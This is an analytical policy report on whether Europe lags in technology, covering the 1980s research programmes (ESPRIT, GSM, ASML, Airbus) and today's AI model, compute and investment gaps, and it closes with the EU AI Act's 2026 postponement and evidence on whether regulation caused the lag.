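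ESPRIT's effect is similarly uncertain. European chip makers' rapid loss of ground ended at almost exactly the time the programme began, but ESPRIT is unlikely to have been the cause, since precompetitive research could hardly have supported sales so soon and the programme was a small part of the Community's research. A more likely reason is that European firms settled into chips for cars, industrial machinery and power supplies, where they had strong customers nearby and less competition from mass producers. Nobody can rule out that ESPRIT helped them stay there.

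### Three European successes

Europe did catch up or take the lead in three industries, and the way it did so helps to show what was missing elsewhere.

In the early 1980s European countries were building mostly incompatible mobile telephone networks, so a British car phone was useless in France. In 1982 the association of national telephone monopolies set up a group to design a single digital system, which became GSM. The group tested companies' competing prototypes in Paris in 1986. The next year operators from 13 countries signed an agreement to open GSM networks in 1991, and a Community law required governments to set aside the same radio frequencies for them. Manufacturers therefore knew four years in advance that a dozen large customers would buy equipment built to one design. GSM passed a billion users in 2004.

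Research programmes played a modest part. Scientists in COST, an older European scheme that links nationally funded research, measured how radio signals scatter off hills and buildings, and the designers of GSM used their results. RACE started too late to shape GSM and spent its mobile research money mainly on the next generation. The biggest winners, Ericsson and Nokia, came from Sweden and Finland, which did not join the EU until 1995.

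ASML owes more to public research. Philips and ASM International, a Dutch maker of chip equipment, founded the company in 1984, using a machine that Philips had developed on its own. ESPRIT later paid for part of the work on ASML's deep ultraviolet machines and their lenses. Much of the early research on the next technology, extreme ultraviolet light, took place in American government laboratories, and ASML joined the American consortium in 1999. EU and national programmes also helped. But in 2012 three customers, Intel, TSMC and Samsung, promised about €1.4 billion towards ASML's research and bought 23 percent of its shares.

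By comparison, EU funding for the whole Dutch chip industry averaged €66 million a year between 2015 and 2022, according to the European Court of Auditors. The Dutch government gave two of the industry's companies tax reductions worth €3.1 billion between 2018 and 2022, more than nine times as much per year. Even in the best case for research grants, they were a small part of public support, and the customers were at least as important.

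ASML is now the only company that sells extreme ultraviolet machines. The European Commission expects the EU's share of chip-making equipment to rise from 27.9 percent in 2023 to 33.5 percent in 2030, mainly because of ASML. No other part of the European chip industry has a share close to that.

Airbus got its money differently. France and Germany started it in 1970 as a consortium to build one airliner, and Spain and Britain joined later. The governments paid much of the cost of developing each aircraft through launch aid, a loan that the company repays out of sales, so taxpayers lost the money if an aircraft sold badly. Britain made the wings and Germany much of the fuselage. Because the partners made different parts, they had little reason to hide their best technology from one another, as with ASML and its suppliers. The Framework Programme began funding aeronautics only in 1989, two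 years after the first flight of the A320, the aircraft that made Airbus a serious rival to Boeing.

Figures from Dosi and colleagues show the effect on trade. France, Germany, Italy and Britain together raised their share of world aerospace exports from 43 percent in 1996 to 47 percent in 2002, while the American share fell from 41 to 36 percent. Europe caught up in aerospace, but its support for the industry led to a trade dispute with the United States. The World Trade Organization later ruled that some of the launch aid broke its rules, as did some American support for Boeing, and each side put tariffs on the other's goods before they agreed on a truce in 2021. Export shares cannot show whether European taxpayers got their money's worth.

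A common standard or a large subsidy did not guarantee success. Europe tried to repeat GSM with high-definition television and failed. From 1986 a large EUREKA project developed a European system called HD-MAC, and Community law required satellite broadcasters to use the family of standards to which it belonged. American engineers then showed that an all-digital signal could carry high-definition pictures using much less bandwidth, and the Commission gave up on HD-MAC in 1993. Broadcasters had never been keen on it, whereas the telephone operators had designed GSM themselves. Similarly, the governments behind Concorde were as eager as those behind Airbus, but almost no airlines wanted the aircraft.

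### The "European paradox"

By the 1990s the Commission was arguing that the gap persisted because Europe did excellent science but was bad at turning it into products. People called this the European paradox, and the Commission's 1995 Green Paper on innovation made the idea popular. As evidence, the Commission pointed out that Europe published slightly more scientific papers than the United States and Japan for each euro of research spending outside business, but obtained fewer patents for each euro that business spent on research. If this was right, Europe needed better links between laboratories and companies, which the Framework Programmes were already working to provide.

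Dosi and colleagues argued that the data barely supported the paradox, which appeared mostly in reports written by or for the Commission. By the late 1990s Europe published more papers in total than America, but it also had more people. The table gives their publication figures for 1997 to 2001.

| | United States | EU (15 members) | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers per 1,000 inhabitants | 4.64 | 3.60 | 5.84 |
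| Citations per 1,000 inhabitants | 39.75 | 23.03 | 42.60 |
| University researchers per 1,000 inhabitants | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Papers per university researcher | 6.80 | 4.30 | 6.99 |
| Papers among the most cited 1 percent, per university researcher | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.10 |

On publication and citation figures, European science itself lagged behind that of the United States. The EU had more university researchers for its population, but on average each published less and wrote only a third as many of the most cited papers. In computer science, the field closest to the old programmes, Europe's average citation record was disappointing.

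The three economists also found little sign that links between universities and industry were weak. Companies paid for 6.8 percent of university research in the EU, compared with 6.3 percent in the United States and 2.3 percent in Japan. They thought the trouble lay in the science and in the companies. Business spent much less on research in Europe than in America, and of the 250 largest information technology firms in the world, 139 were American and 33 European. At Cambridge, where the computer science was excellent and every arrangement for passing it on was in place, the companies that benefited were foreign, such as Microsoft and Fujitsu.

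Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. The database of papers favours journals in English, which makes America and Britain look stronger, and countries differ in whom they count as a university researcher. A company's contribution to a university's budget is weak evidence of whether it uses the results. The Green Paper measured output relative to spending, while its critics measured output relative to population, and a continent that spends less on research can be efficient and still fall behind. The critics have a stronger case when they say that Europe's problem is therefore too little good research and too few strong companies.

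Britain comes closer to a paradox than the rest of Europe, because it matched or beat the United States on most of these measures yet lost its main computer and chip companies. Chips may be another exception. In 2026 the European Commission described a persistent gap between "lab" and "fab" (a chip factory) and said the main difficulty had moved from invention to large-scale production. Europe's strong chip research and low share of factories support this. The Commission's remedy in the first Chips Act was more pilot lines, small factories where companies can try out a new process. These help a firm that plans to build a full factory, but they do not create such firms or provide them with customers.

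Dosi and colleagues wanted the EU to stop paying for networks and fund excellent basic science on merit alone. They welcomed plans for a European research council, which the EU set up in 2007. They also recommended a return to industrial policy, crediting the interventions of the 1960s and 1970s with Europe's strength in telecommunications and aircraft. They admitted that the period had many failures. The largest was in computers, and Airbus's success does not show how governments could avoid another *Plan calcul*.

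### Testing the explanations

Recipients most often explain the result by saying that the programmes were too small. For chip factories this is clearly part of the explanation, as the auditors' figures show, but it is less convincing for research. If money had been the main obstacle, the national champions that received most of it should have done better than the rest, yet France's computer industry did not, despite being among the most heavily subsidised in Europe. Germany's failed offer to Intel also suggests that money was not the main obstacle, since a company that doubts whether it can sell what a factory makes will not build it, even when the state pays a third of the cost.

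Another explanation is that the research was too far from products. Critics of the paradox describe precompetitive research as "a sort of limbo" in which firms seek Community money for subjects too marginal to justify spending their own. This fits what ESPRIT's reviewers found about the early work plans, and the lasting gains from Horizon 2020's grants to small firms with products almost ready to sell. But being close to the market was not enough by itself. HD-MAC was close to the market and still failed. In the mid-1980s the German and Dutch governments also paid Siemens and Philips to develop advanced memory chips for sale, but Philips dropped its part in 1990, and Qimonda, the memory company that grew out of Siemens, went bankrupt in 2009.

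The programmes may also have backed the wrong companies. Half of the money in ESPRIT's first phase went to the Twelve, but the firms that did best afterwards were mostly outside that group, like Ericsson, Nokia and ARM's parent Acorn, or at its edge, like ASML. Nobody could have picked these winners in 1982, and most of the small companies of the time disappeared. But governments could have given the established firms less control over the work plans at no extra cost. The fate of those firms also depended partly on their industry, though, since Siemens and Philips are still large and profitable outside computers and consumer electronics.

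After Alvey, Oakley concluded that framework conditions explained the result, and the evidence since then supports him. GSM worked because governments and operators created one market where there had been a dozen. For chips today, the European Court of Auditors lists high energy prices and dependence on imported materials among the obstacles, and the Commission adds slow permits and a shortage of private capital for growing companies. In *Science, Technology and Broad Industrial Policy*, a summary of studies of six European countries from 1975 to 1997, Sharp (2001) judged Ireland the most successful. Its government used European regional funds to train engineers and technicians, and coordinated this training with its efforts to attract foreign companies. Sharp called the European research programmes "helpful but not seminal" in the changes in all six countries, and thought that governments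 had mostly reacted to shifts that had already happened.

Framework conditions cannot explain everything, because ASML had the same energy prices, capital markets and labour laws as every other company in the Netherlands. It escaped the limits of the European market by selling to Asia and America. A maker of lithography machines has only a handful of customers worldwide and can visit them all, whereas a computer maker in the 1980s had thousands, most of them at home and many of them governments. Computer makers therefore depended far more on conditions in their home countries.

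Finally, the technology developed in ways that the planners of the early 1980s did not expect. The computer business split into layers, although they had expected large firms to go on designing, making and selling whole systems. Intel made the processors and Microsoft the software for machines that anyone could assemble, which left the old integrated companies with nothing special to sell. IBM nearly failed for the same reason. RACE designed a broadband network for telephone companies to run, but the internet took its place. In chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC showed from 1987 that a factory could make a business of manufacturing other companies' designs, which allowed companies without factories, such as Nvidia, to concentrate on designing.

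According to European Commission figures for 2023, EU firms had 17.7 percent of world revenue among companies that both design and make their own chips, the type that dominated the industry in 1984. They had 0.8 percent among companies that only design chips and 0.9 percent among factories that make chips to order. Europe has done reasonably well in the business that existed when ESPRIT began, but it is weak in the two kinds of company that hardly existed then. No forecast of the early 1980s mentioned either kind.

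## Are today's claims that Europe is behind in AI accurate?

Claims that Europe is behind in AI are accurate about production. Europe is far behind the United States and China in making leading AI models, and it has little of the computing power needed to train them. The claims are much weaker about use, where Europe is not clearly behind. Europe also leads the world in the machines that print the most advanced chips.

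### The new lag argument

The main text behind today's claims that Europe is behind in AI is *The Future of European Competitiveness*, a report that Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, wrote for the Commission in 2024. Its argument follows the same five steps as the Commission's ESPRIT proposal of 1983. Draghi measured a gap in productivity, which he traced mostly to America's technology companies, and noted that American developers had built about 70 percent of the large general-purpose AI models since 2017. He expected AI to widen the gap and pointed to heavier American and Chinese investment. He called for an extra €750 billion to €800 billion of investment a year, or 4.4 to 4.7 percent of the EU's GDP. Without it, he wrote, Europe would have to give up some of its ambitions for its welfare states, the climate or its independence.

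The Twelve had asked for shared research money. Draghi wanted that too, but he put more weight on problems such as Europe's fragmented market, expensive energy and scarce risk capital. Nearly 30 percent of the European start-ups that became worth more than $1 billion between 2008 and 2021 had moved their headquarters abroad. He thought it was too late for Europe to build rivals to the big American cloud companies and wanted it to apply AI in industries where it was already strong.

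The Commission's own plans focus more on production. In February 2025 its president, Ursula von der Leyen, announced InvestAI, a plan to raise €200 billion for AI. In April the Commission promised in its AI Continent Action Plan to at least triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years. McNeil (2026), in *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories*, quotes a June 2026 report in which the Commission expected European businesses and public authorities to keep relying on American AI providers.

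By September von der Leyen was less ambitious. She argued in a speech that Europe need not develop the frontier (the most capable technology of the day) to gain the most from it, according to the Chinese commentary *欧洲二百年历史红利，真的快吃光了* (非凡油条, 2026). *Mistral and DeepL CEOs push back on Europe quitting frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports two objections. Arthur Mensch, who runs the French developer Mistral, warned that Europe would get "leftovers", and the head of the translation company DeepL said that "we need our own models". Like the Twelve, both executives know the business well and would gain from the policy they recommend.

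### Counting models

Stanford University's AI Index counted 59 notable models from the United States in 2025, 35 from China and two from Europe, according to *Mistral能撑起欧洲AI希望，追上中美的发展水平吗？* (赛博工位, 2026). The previous edition's figures for 2024 were 40, 15 and three. These counts depend on a judgement about which models are notable, and they give the best model the same weight as one that merely attracted attention. Still, no plausible change in the definition would close a gap this large.

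As with the computers that IBM made in France, the count can also depend on whether a model is assigned to the country where it was made or the country of its owner. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 came from the United States. Yet one of its data tables lists Britain as the country of Google DeepMind, which makes Google's Gemini models. DeepMind started in London, and Google bought it in 2014. Google, an American company, decides who may use the results, although the laboratory and many of the jobs are in Britain.

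### How to measure a lag in months

Analysts often convert a gap in test scores into time. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, does this for open-weight models, whose parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) anyone can download. He measures a model's lag on a given day as the number of days since the public could first use a closed model that scored at least as high.

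His scores come from an index by Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, which puts models released years apart on a single scale. China's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337. Claude Fable 5.1, from the American company Anthropic, had reached that level 64 days before Kimi's weights came out on 4 November 2026. By 3 December the lag was 93 days, because a lag grows by a day each day until the developer that is behind releases a better model. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

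The method understates the lag because the frontier moves in jumps. Suppose the best closed model scores 300 in June, its successor scores 340 in September, and a rival releases a model that scores 305 in December. Under Raschka's rule the rival is three months behind, because the September model was the first to score at least 305. But the rival has barely passed the June model, and counting from June makes the lag six months. Drawing a straight line between the two frontier scores gives a lag of a little over five and a half months. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* describes this problem and favours comparing smooth lines fitted to the scores.

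The estimated lag can nearly double depending on the method. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models trailed by an average of four months in early 2026, or 8 points on its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests. But Epoch AI also estimates that the best score on that index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, gaining 8 points takes almost seven months.

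The measured lag also depends on the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?* puts the lag at four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so private tests are the better guide. When Artificial Analysis moved to an index built mostly on private material in October 2026, the gap between the best closed model and the best open one grew from 3 points to 12.

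### Where the best European model stands

Europe's best model is Mistral Large 4, whose weights Mistral published on 29 October 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Mistral* gives it 26 points on the new index. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led in October with 58, and Kimi K3.1 Pro had 46.

Descriptions of this result vary widely. Saillofest's *Avec son nouveau modèle, Mistral place la France au troisième rang mondial* (2026) ranked France third in the world. 商傳媒's *Artificial Analysis評測出爐 Mistral Large 4預覽版獲38分* (2026) put the preview version 64th among 225 models. Maier's *Le Chonk on the Scales* (2026) called the finished version the strongest open-weight model from outside China, though Ergo came out three weeks later. These statements are compatible because the United States and China each have many developers, most of them with several models on the list.

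Raschka's article names only the Chinese and American leaders, but a comparison with GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, allows a rough estimate for Mistral. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, rates GLM-5.2 about as good at hacking tasks as closed models that were four to seven months older, which means the frontier of roughly November 2025 to February 2026. Mistral's preview beat GLM-5.2 by 38 points to 34 on Artificial Analysis's older index, so Mistral Large 4 was probably no more than about eleven months behind when it came out.

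The other model is GLM-5.3, which scores 32 points on the new index to 26 for Mistral's model. Barry measured GLM-5.3's lag in October in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. If Mistral is further behind than that, its lag was between six and eleven months. This estimate applies lags from hacking tests to a comparison of general ability, so it could easily be wrong by a few months.

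Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, ranging from four to fourteen, according to Epoch AI. Mistral's lag behind the frontier is therefore not hopeless. But Europe has no other developer close to Mistral, whereas *Mistral's new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* (Downing, 2026) names four Chinese developers with better open models than Mistral's.

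Mistral was once much closer to the leading models. Epoch AI's *Mistral Large 2* gives that July 2024 model a score of 128. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the best models of that summer, has 130, a difference within the margin of error. Mistral then fell far behind. Its second-best model family today, Medium 3.5, scores 5 on the index where Large 4 scores 26. An assessment of Europe that depends on one company can therefore change with a single release.

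### Computing power, money, people and machines

The gap in computing power is wider than the gap in models. According to Prosus, a technology investor, the EU has less than 5 percent of the world's AI computing power and the United States about 75 percent. Prosus also reports that Europe hosts about 16 percent of the world's data centres, so most of them do ordinary work such as storing files and running websites. The AI computing figures come from a database of known clusters, and companies do not announce all of theirs. The true shares could be several points higher or lower without changing the ranking.

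Mistral trained Large 4 on about 3,800 Nvidia chips. Nolan (2026), in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*, quotes the company's vice-president of science, Pierre Stock, saying that this was "a fraction of what all the competitors use". A lack of chips may be holding Mistral back, but the fact that it came this close to its competitors with so few is evidence that performance doesn't depend on computing power alone.

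Private AI investment in 2025 was $285.9 billion in the United States and $21 billion in Europe, according to Stanford figures reported in the Chinese news article *欧盟首次就AI竞争力开会* (陈, 2026). European politicians quote this ratio of nearly fourteen to one more often than the Chinese figure of $12.4 billion. China attracted less private investment than Europe but released 35 notable models to Europe's two. The Chinese total leaves out state money and most of what large companies such as Alibaba spend from their own profits, so China's actual spending was much larger. The comparison still suggests that outside investment alone does not decide who builds good models. Europe may also lack big technology companies that can pay for their own laboratories.

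Skilled people are harder to count. In 2024 the Berlin think tank interface estimated from online career profiles that Europe had about 30 percent more AI professionals per head than the United States. The term covers everyone from data analysts to the few hundred people who can train a leading model, so Europe could be ahead on this measure and still be short of top specialists. American companies have trained some of Europe's best specialists, including Mistral's three founders, who came from Google DeepMind and Meta.

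Europe is ahead in chip-making equipment, thanks to the Dutch company ASML. This gives Europe some bargaining power, since nobody can make the most advanced AI chips without its machines. But European developers still buy their AI chips from Nvidia, as developers elsewhere do.

### Producing AI and using it

Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, found that 20 percent of EU firms with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, up from 13.5 percent a year earlier. The US Census Bureau's figure for American firms was about 18 percent at the end of 2025. The American survey includes smaller firms and asks only about the previous two weeks, so the figures don't establish that Europe was ahead, but there is no sign of a large gap. Adoption varies much more within Europe, from 42 percent of firms in Denmark to 5 percent in Romania.

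Some European countries are ahead of the United States in the share of people who use AI. Microsoft estimated from its own usage data that about 44 percent of working-age people in France and 28 percent in the United States used AI in the second half of 2025. These estimates don't measure how heavily people use AI or how far firms have rebuilt their work around it. American firms may well use AI more intensively, but nobody has comparable figures for that.

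Krugman's argument about productivity implies that a lag in using a technology should worry Europe more than a lag in producing it. In 1984 Europeans spent about a quarter as much per head on semiconductors as Americans did. By contrast, the evidence that Europe lags in using AI today is thin.

The main argument for producing AI models in Europe is now that it would reduce dependence on foreign suppliers. In June 2026 a US export-control order forced Anthropic to suspend access to its two newest models for nearly three weeks. Stock told Nolan that customers in finance, manufacturing and health care now ask above all for "business continuity". Europe faced the same problem in the 1960s, when Washington refused export licences for computers bound for France.

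An open-weight model from any country solves part of the problem, since a firm that has downloaded the weights can keep using them. Stock responds that governments may restrict Chinese models, and that a developer could alter a model so that it leaks a company's secrets. The second risk is hard to rule out by inspecting the model, and it is a fair argument for having at least one European developer, although Europe would still depend on American chips.

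### The remedies

The table lists the main schemes. The last column gives the prediction each scheme implies, which its backers may not have stated in those words.

| Scheme | Money promised | Progress so far | Implied prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| InvestAI | €200 billion, of which €50 billion public | Mostly pledges and existing EU programmes | Each public euro will bring in three private ones |
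| AI factories | About €10 billion for 2021–27, including supercomputers | 19 centres | Start-ups and researchers will build models they could not otherwise afford |
| AI gigafactories | €30 billion, of which €10 billion public | About €1 billion committed by July 2026 | European developers will be able to train frontier models |
| Successor to Horizon Europe | €175 billion proposed for 2028–34 | Nothing spent, budget under negotiation | Joint research will make European firms more competitive |
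| Britain's compute plan | Up to £2 billion by 2030 | A £225 million supercomputer in Bristol opened in 2025 | Public AI computing power will grow twentyfold by 2030 |

Britain's prediction is the easiest to check because it has a number and a date. But it is a promise about how much the government will buy, and Britain could keep it even if no British company did better.

The gigafactories are the biggest new scheme. Each would have at least 100,000 advanced chips, about 26 times as many as Mistral used for Large 4. The original plan was for four or five sites and €20 billion, but when the Commission invited bids in July 2026, it wanted up to seven sites and €30 billion. Stan (2026) reported in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories' in a €30bn bid* that only about €1 billion of this was committed. The rest depends on investors and on national governments, several of which were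 slow to budget for it. In late October the EU body that runs the scheme announced a second extension of the bidding deadline, which had already moved from November 2026 to February 2027.

A data centre takes about 42 months to build in Germany and 24 in the United States, according to 非凡油条. Even if work could start in February 2027, a gigafactory built at the German pace would not open until August 2030. The wait for a grid connection around Frankfurt and Paris is usually seven to ten years, according to 赛博工位.

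The Commission expects the seven sites to more than double the capacity of its 19 existing centres, but the EU's share of the world's AI computing power also depends on how much other regions build. If the sites doubled all the AI computing power in the EU, including private centres, while the rest of the world built nothing, that share would rise from 5 percent to between 9 and 10 percent. If the rest of the world also doubled its capacity, the share would stay at 5 percent. European chip output grew for a decade after 2012 but lost share because output elsewhere grew faster.

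### How the plans differ from those of the 1980s

Public money is a larger part of the effort this time. The Community contributed about 3 percent as much to ESPRIT's first phase as the Community's industry spent on research in the field. The €10 billion for gigafactories equals more than half of all private AI investment in Europe in 2025, or about a tenth of that investment each year if governments spread the money over five years. The full €10 billion equals 4 percent of American private AI investment in 2025.

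Incumbents have less control than in earlier programmes. Mistral, the best European developer, was founded in 2023 and could not have reached that position under a scheme that the Twelve designed. Older firms still matter as investors and customers. ASML put €1.3 billion into Mistral in 2025, and large companies, including Airbus and Siemens, joined a group whose backers pledged €150 billion towards InvestAI. Pledges are easy to make, though, and companies can count investment they had already planned. The gigafactories could bring incumbents back, since few start-ups can help finance a site costing more than €4 billion.

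Private capital is easier to raise than it was, at least for Europe's leading AI company. In September 2026 Mistral raised €3 billion, with Samsung among the investors, at a valuation of more than €21 billion. The plans do not address additionality, meaning whether a company in that position needs public money at all.

Demand has had the least attention. The Commission's strategy for the use of AI, published in October 2025, came with about €1 billion, a tenth of the public money planned for gigafactories. A gigafactory needs customers for 100,000 chips, and Mistral, the most obvious one, has been building its own data centres. European developers need customers too, but in October 2026 Ecosia, a Berlin search-engine company, dropped Mistral's models for better-performing open ones because of repeated technical problems. By Artificial Analysis's measurements, Mistral Large 4 also costs more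 per test task than OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol ($2.06 against $1.27) and scores less than half as high. Governments could order their departments to buy European models anyway, but GEC's Series 63 computer and the *Plan calcul* are reasons to be careful about doing so.

### Could the leaders pull away?

AI may differ from chips and computers because it can help build better AI. Developers already use their models to write code and run experiments. The company with the best model may improve faster than its rivals, so a lag of seven months could grow to years. *Europe 2031*, a scenario several AI researchers published in June 2026, uses this reasoning to describe a Europe that has become poor and irrelevant because it did not invest in computing power.

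If the argument is right, lags should be growing, but mostly they are not. OpenAI's GPT-4 led Epoch AI's index for about a year after its release in March 2023, and no model since has led for much more than three months. Those shorter leads show how closely American companies compete with one another, so the record of the followers is more relevant to Europe. AISI found that open-weight models were four to seven months behind on hacking tasks in 2026, compared with six to ten for most of 2025.

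Two points weaken this reply. Epoch AI estimates that the best scores have been rising almost twice as fast since April 2024, so a seven-month lag now covers nearly twice as much progress. Raschka also points out that laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with private models. If a company started to pull away by using its own best model for research, public tests would not show it while the company kept that model private.

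In *Why Europe must step out of this AI race*, a reply to the scenario, Caudron wants Europe to compete on how well it uses AI. The adoption figures make that a realistic goal. He also argues that no superpower could use its lead as a weapon without bringing down the world order. The June export order is a counterexample, since Washington cut off two models for three weeks without causing such a collapse.

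The danger of a runaway lead is a poor argument for the gigafactories. If the leaders are about to pull away, the seven sites will be too late and too small, since they may open around 2030 and will cost in total about an eighth of one year's American private investment in AI. Otherwise, Europe has time to find out who would use the sites before it builds all seven.

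## Does the record support relaxing AI safety rules in order to catch up?

The record gives little support for relaxing AI safety rules to catch up. Rules can cost firms money and investment, and economists have measured some of the damage. But Europe fell behind in AI before its AI rules applied. The duties the EU postponed in 2026 mostly concern uses of AI, such as sorting job applications, that have little to do with building leading models.

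According to the safety trade-off argument, AI safety rules reduce competitiveness, so those who are behind should delay or loosen them. The argument works only if all four of its premises are true: Europe is behind, the rules cause a material part of the lag, loosening them would narrow it, and the gain would outweigh the added risk. Europe does lag in making AI models and in the computing power they require, though there is little evidence that it lags in using AI. The other three premises are harder to judge.

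### What the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024, and its requirements take effect in stages. It bans a few practices, such as scoring people on their social behaviour. Most of its requirements apply to high-risk systems. Some of these are stand-alone programs that help to decide who gets a job, a school place or a loan. The others are parts of products, such as lifts and medical devices, that already have their own safety laws.

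Before a company sells applicant-ranking software in the EU, it has to work out how the software could harm people, reduce those risks, check the training data for bias, and write technical documentation. The software must keep logs, meet accuracy and security standards, and let a person step in. An employer who buys it has lighter duties, such as putting a competent person in charge of it.

General-purpose models, the large models behind chatbots, have separate rules. Every developer must document its model, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also test them for large-scale dangers, reduce those dangers, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

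The EU AI Act covers American and Chinese companies that sell in the EU as well as European ones, so it does not automatically put European companies at a disadvantage. However, the fixed costs of compliance are a heavier burden for a small firm than for Google.

### How the delay came about

In June 2025 Poland suggested pausing the application of the AI Act, and the Czech Republic wanted a pause of at least two years, according to IAPP's *European Commission holds firm on AI Act implementation timeline*. A month later the heads of more than 40 European companies, including ASML, Philips, Siemens and Mistral, asked for a "two-year clock-stop" on the rules for both high-risk systems and general-purpose models, as Kroet (2025) reported in *Europe's top CEOs call for Commission to slow down on AI Act*. The Commission refused, and the duties on general-purpose models began on schedule that August.

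Germany and France then took up the cause, calling on 18 November for a 12-month postponement of parts of the Act, according to AFP's *Merz, Macron vow to fight for European digital 'sovereignty'* (2025). Anne Le Hénanff, the French minister for AI, said that the United States and China were leading the race and that "we simply cannot afford to hinder our companies' ability to innovate." Her German colleague, Karsten Wildberger, wanted Europe to build the products first and then take their safety very seriously. Armangau and Genovese (2025) quote both ministers in *France and Germany support simplification push for digital rules* and report that some members of the European Parliament feared the change would mainly benefit American technology companies.

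The next day, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law amending the AI Act. It gave a more practical reason for delay than the ministers had. A company that follows official European standards is legally presumed to comply with the Act, but the standards did not exist. The Commission had ordered them in 2023, and the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025). Several governments had also failed to appoint the authorities that would enforce the rules.

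Industry groups mostly welcomed the proposal, but consumer groups, trade unions and human rights organisations opposed it, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt 2026), a briefing for the Parliament. Finance Watch, a group that campaigns for the public interest in financial regulation, told Euronews (2025) that the Commission's plans amounted to a strategy of "deregulate to accelerate" and warned that a biased model could deny someone a loan without the person knowing. The EU's data protection authorities supported the general aim but objected to some details, including a plan to stop registering systems that their makers had judged not to be high-risk.

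The opponents lost on the delay but won some changes. The Commission had wanted the start date to depend on when standards were ready, but the Council and Parliament chose fixed dates, kept a shorter form of registration, and added a ban on AI that produces child abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. They reached a provisional agreement on 7 May 2026, which Köver (2026) described in *EU-Parlament und Rat einigen sich auf gelockerte Pflichten für die Industrie* as a loosening of duties for industry. The Parliament approved it on 16 June and the Council on 29 June, and it took effect on 27 July, six days before the first high-risk duties would have applied. The dates in the table come from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) and the Parliament's timeline.

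| Duty | Original start | Start now |
|---|---|---|
| Original bans | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged; fines possible from 2 August 2026 |
| Marking AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 for systems already on sale |
| Ban on non-consensual sexual images and child abuse material | – | 2 December 2026 |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
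| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The new law also weakened a duty to train staff who use AI, gave medium-sized companies some of the easier terms that small ones had, and moved most rules on AI in machinery into the EU's machinery law. It postponed the rules that protect job applicants and borrowers, but kept the main duties on general-purpose models, which most directly affect the race to build better models.

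### Do the rules cause the lag?

The timing of the EU's rules weakens the claim that they caused Europe's lag. The AI Act's duties on high-risk systems have never applied to anyone, and its duties on general-purpose models began only in August 2025. In 2024, the United States had produced 40 notable models and Europe three. Britain, which left the EU in 2020 and has no AI act, also has no domestically owned company near the frontier. China has required security assessments for many public chatbots since 2023, yet it is second only to the United States.

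Firms can still react to a law before it applies, and investors may avoid a region where they expect more rules. Europe's data protection law, the GDPR, is a better test because it has applied since May 2018, long enough for economists to study it. Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman compared venture capital deals in the EU and the United States before and after that date. In an early version of their study, weekly deals in the EU fell by about 18 percent relative to the United States, and the average deal shrank by about 40 percent. They looked only at the first months after the law applied, when some investors may have been waiting to see how authorities would enforce it.

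Rebecca Janssen, Reinhold Kesler, Michael Kummer and Joel Waldfogel studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store between 2016 and 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared after the GDPR began, and the number of new ones fell by half. The law applied to any app with European users, so the economists had no clean comparison group and relied largely on the timing of the changes. Some of the lost apps probably handled data carelessly, which the law was meant to discourage. The drop in new apps is more worrying, because some of the apps that were never written might have succeeded.

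Data storage matters more directly for AI. Using records from a cloud computing company, Mert Demirer and three colleagues found that two years after the GDPR, European firms stored 26 percent less data and did 15 percent less computing than comparable American firms. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that websites cut their use of outside technology suppliers by 15 percent soon after the law took effect, and that the market for those suppliers became 17 percent more concentrated. Google gained market share, at least for a time, although the law was intended partly to restrain large American companies.

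These studies show that regulation can do real economic harm, but not that it explains a gap as large as the one in AI. Suppose the early estimates of the GDPR's effect on venture capital were right, and that the effect was permanent and applied fully to AI. Deals would be 18 percent fewer and 40 percent smaller, so European investment would be about half of what it would have been without the GDPR. Europe's $21 billion of private AI investment in 2025 would then have been about $42 billion without the law, against $286 billion in the United States. The ratio would fall from nearly fourteen to one to about seven to one. Most of the gap would remain, even with this generous allowance for the harm done by a much broader law than the AI Act.

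In *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (2024), Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, attributes the gap instead to a fragmented digital market, shallow capital markets, bankruptcy laws and attitudes that punish failure, and Europe's weaker record in attracting foreign talent. She compares institutions, so her case doesn't measure how much regulation contributes to the gap. But if she is right, Europe would lag well behind even with American rules. Mario Draghi names most of the same obstacles but adds the burden of regulation.

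### The rule that Europe relaxed in the 1980s

The backers of ESPRIT also wanted a rule relaxed, but it was a competition rule, not a safety rule. Until Regulation 418/85 took effect in March 1985, rival firms that wanted to be sure their joint research was legal had to ask the Commission for an individual exemption. The regulation spared many of them that step, and it also exempted joint manufacturing or licensing of the results for five years after the first sale. Competing manufacturers qualified only if their combined market share did not exceed 20 percent. Partners still could not fix prices or limit output, and the exemption was due to expire at the end of 1997.

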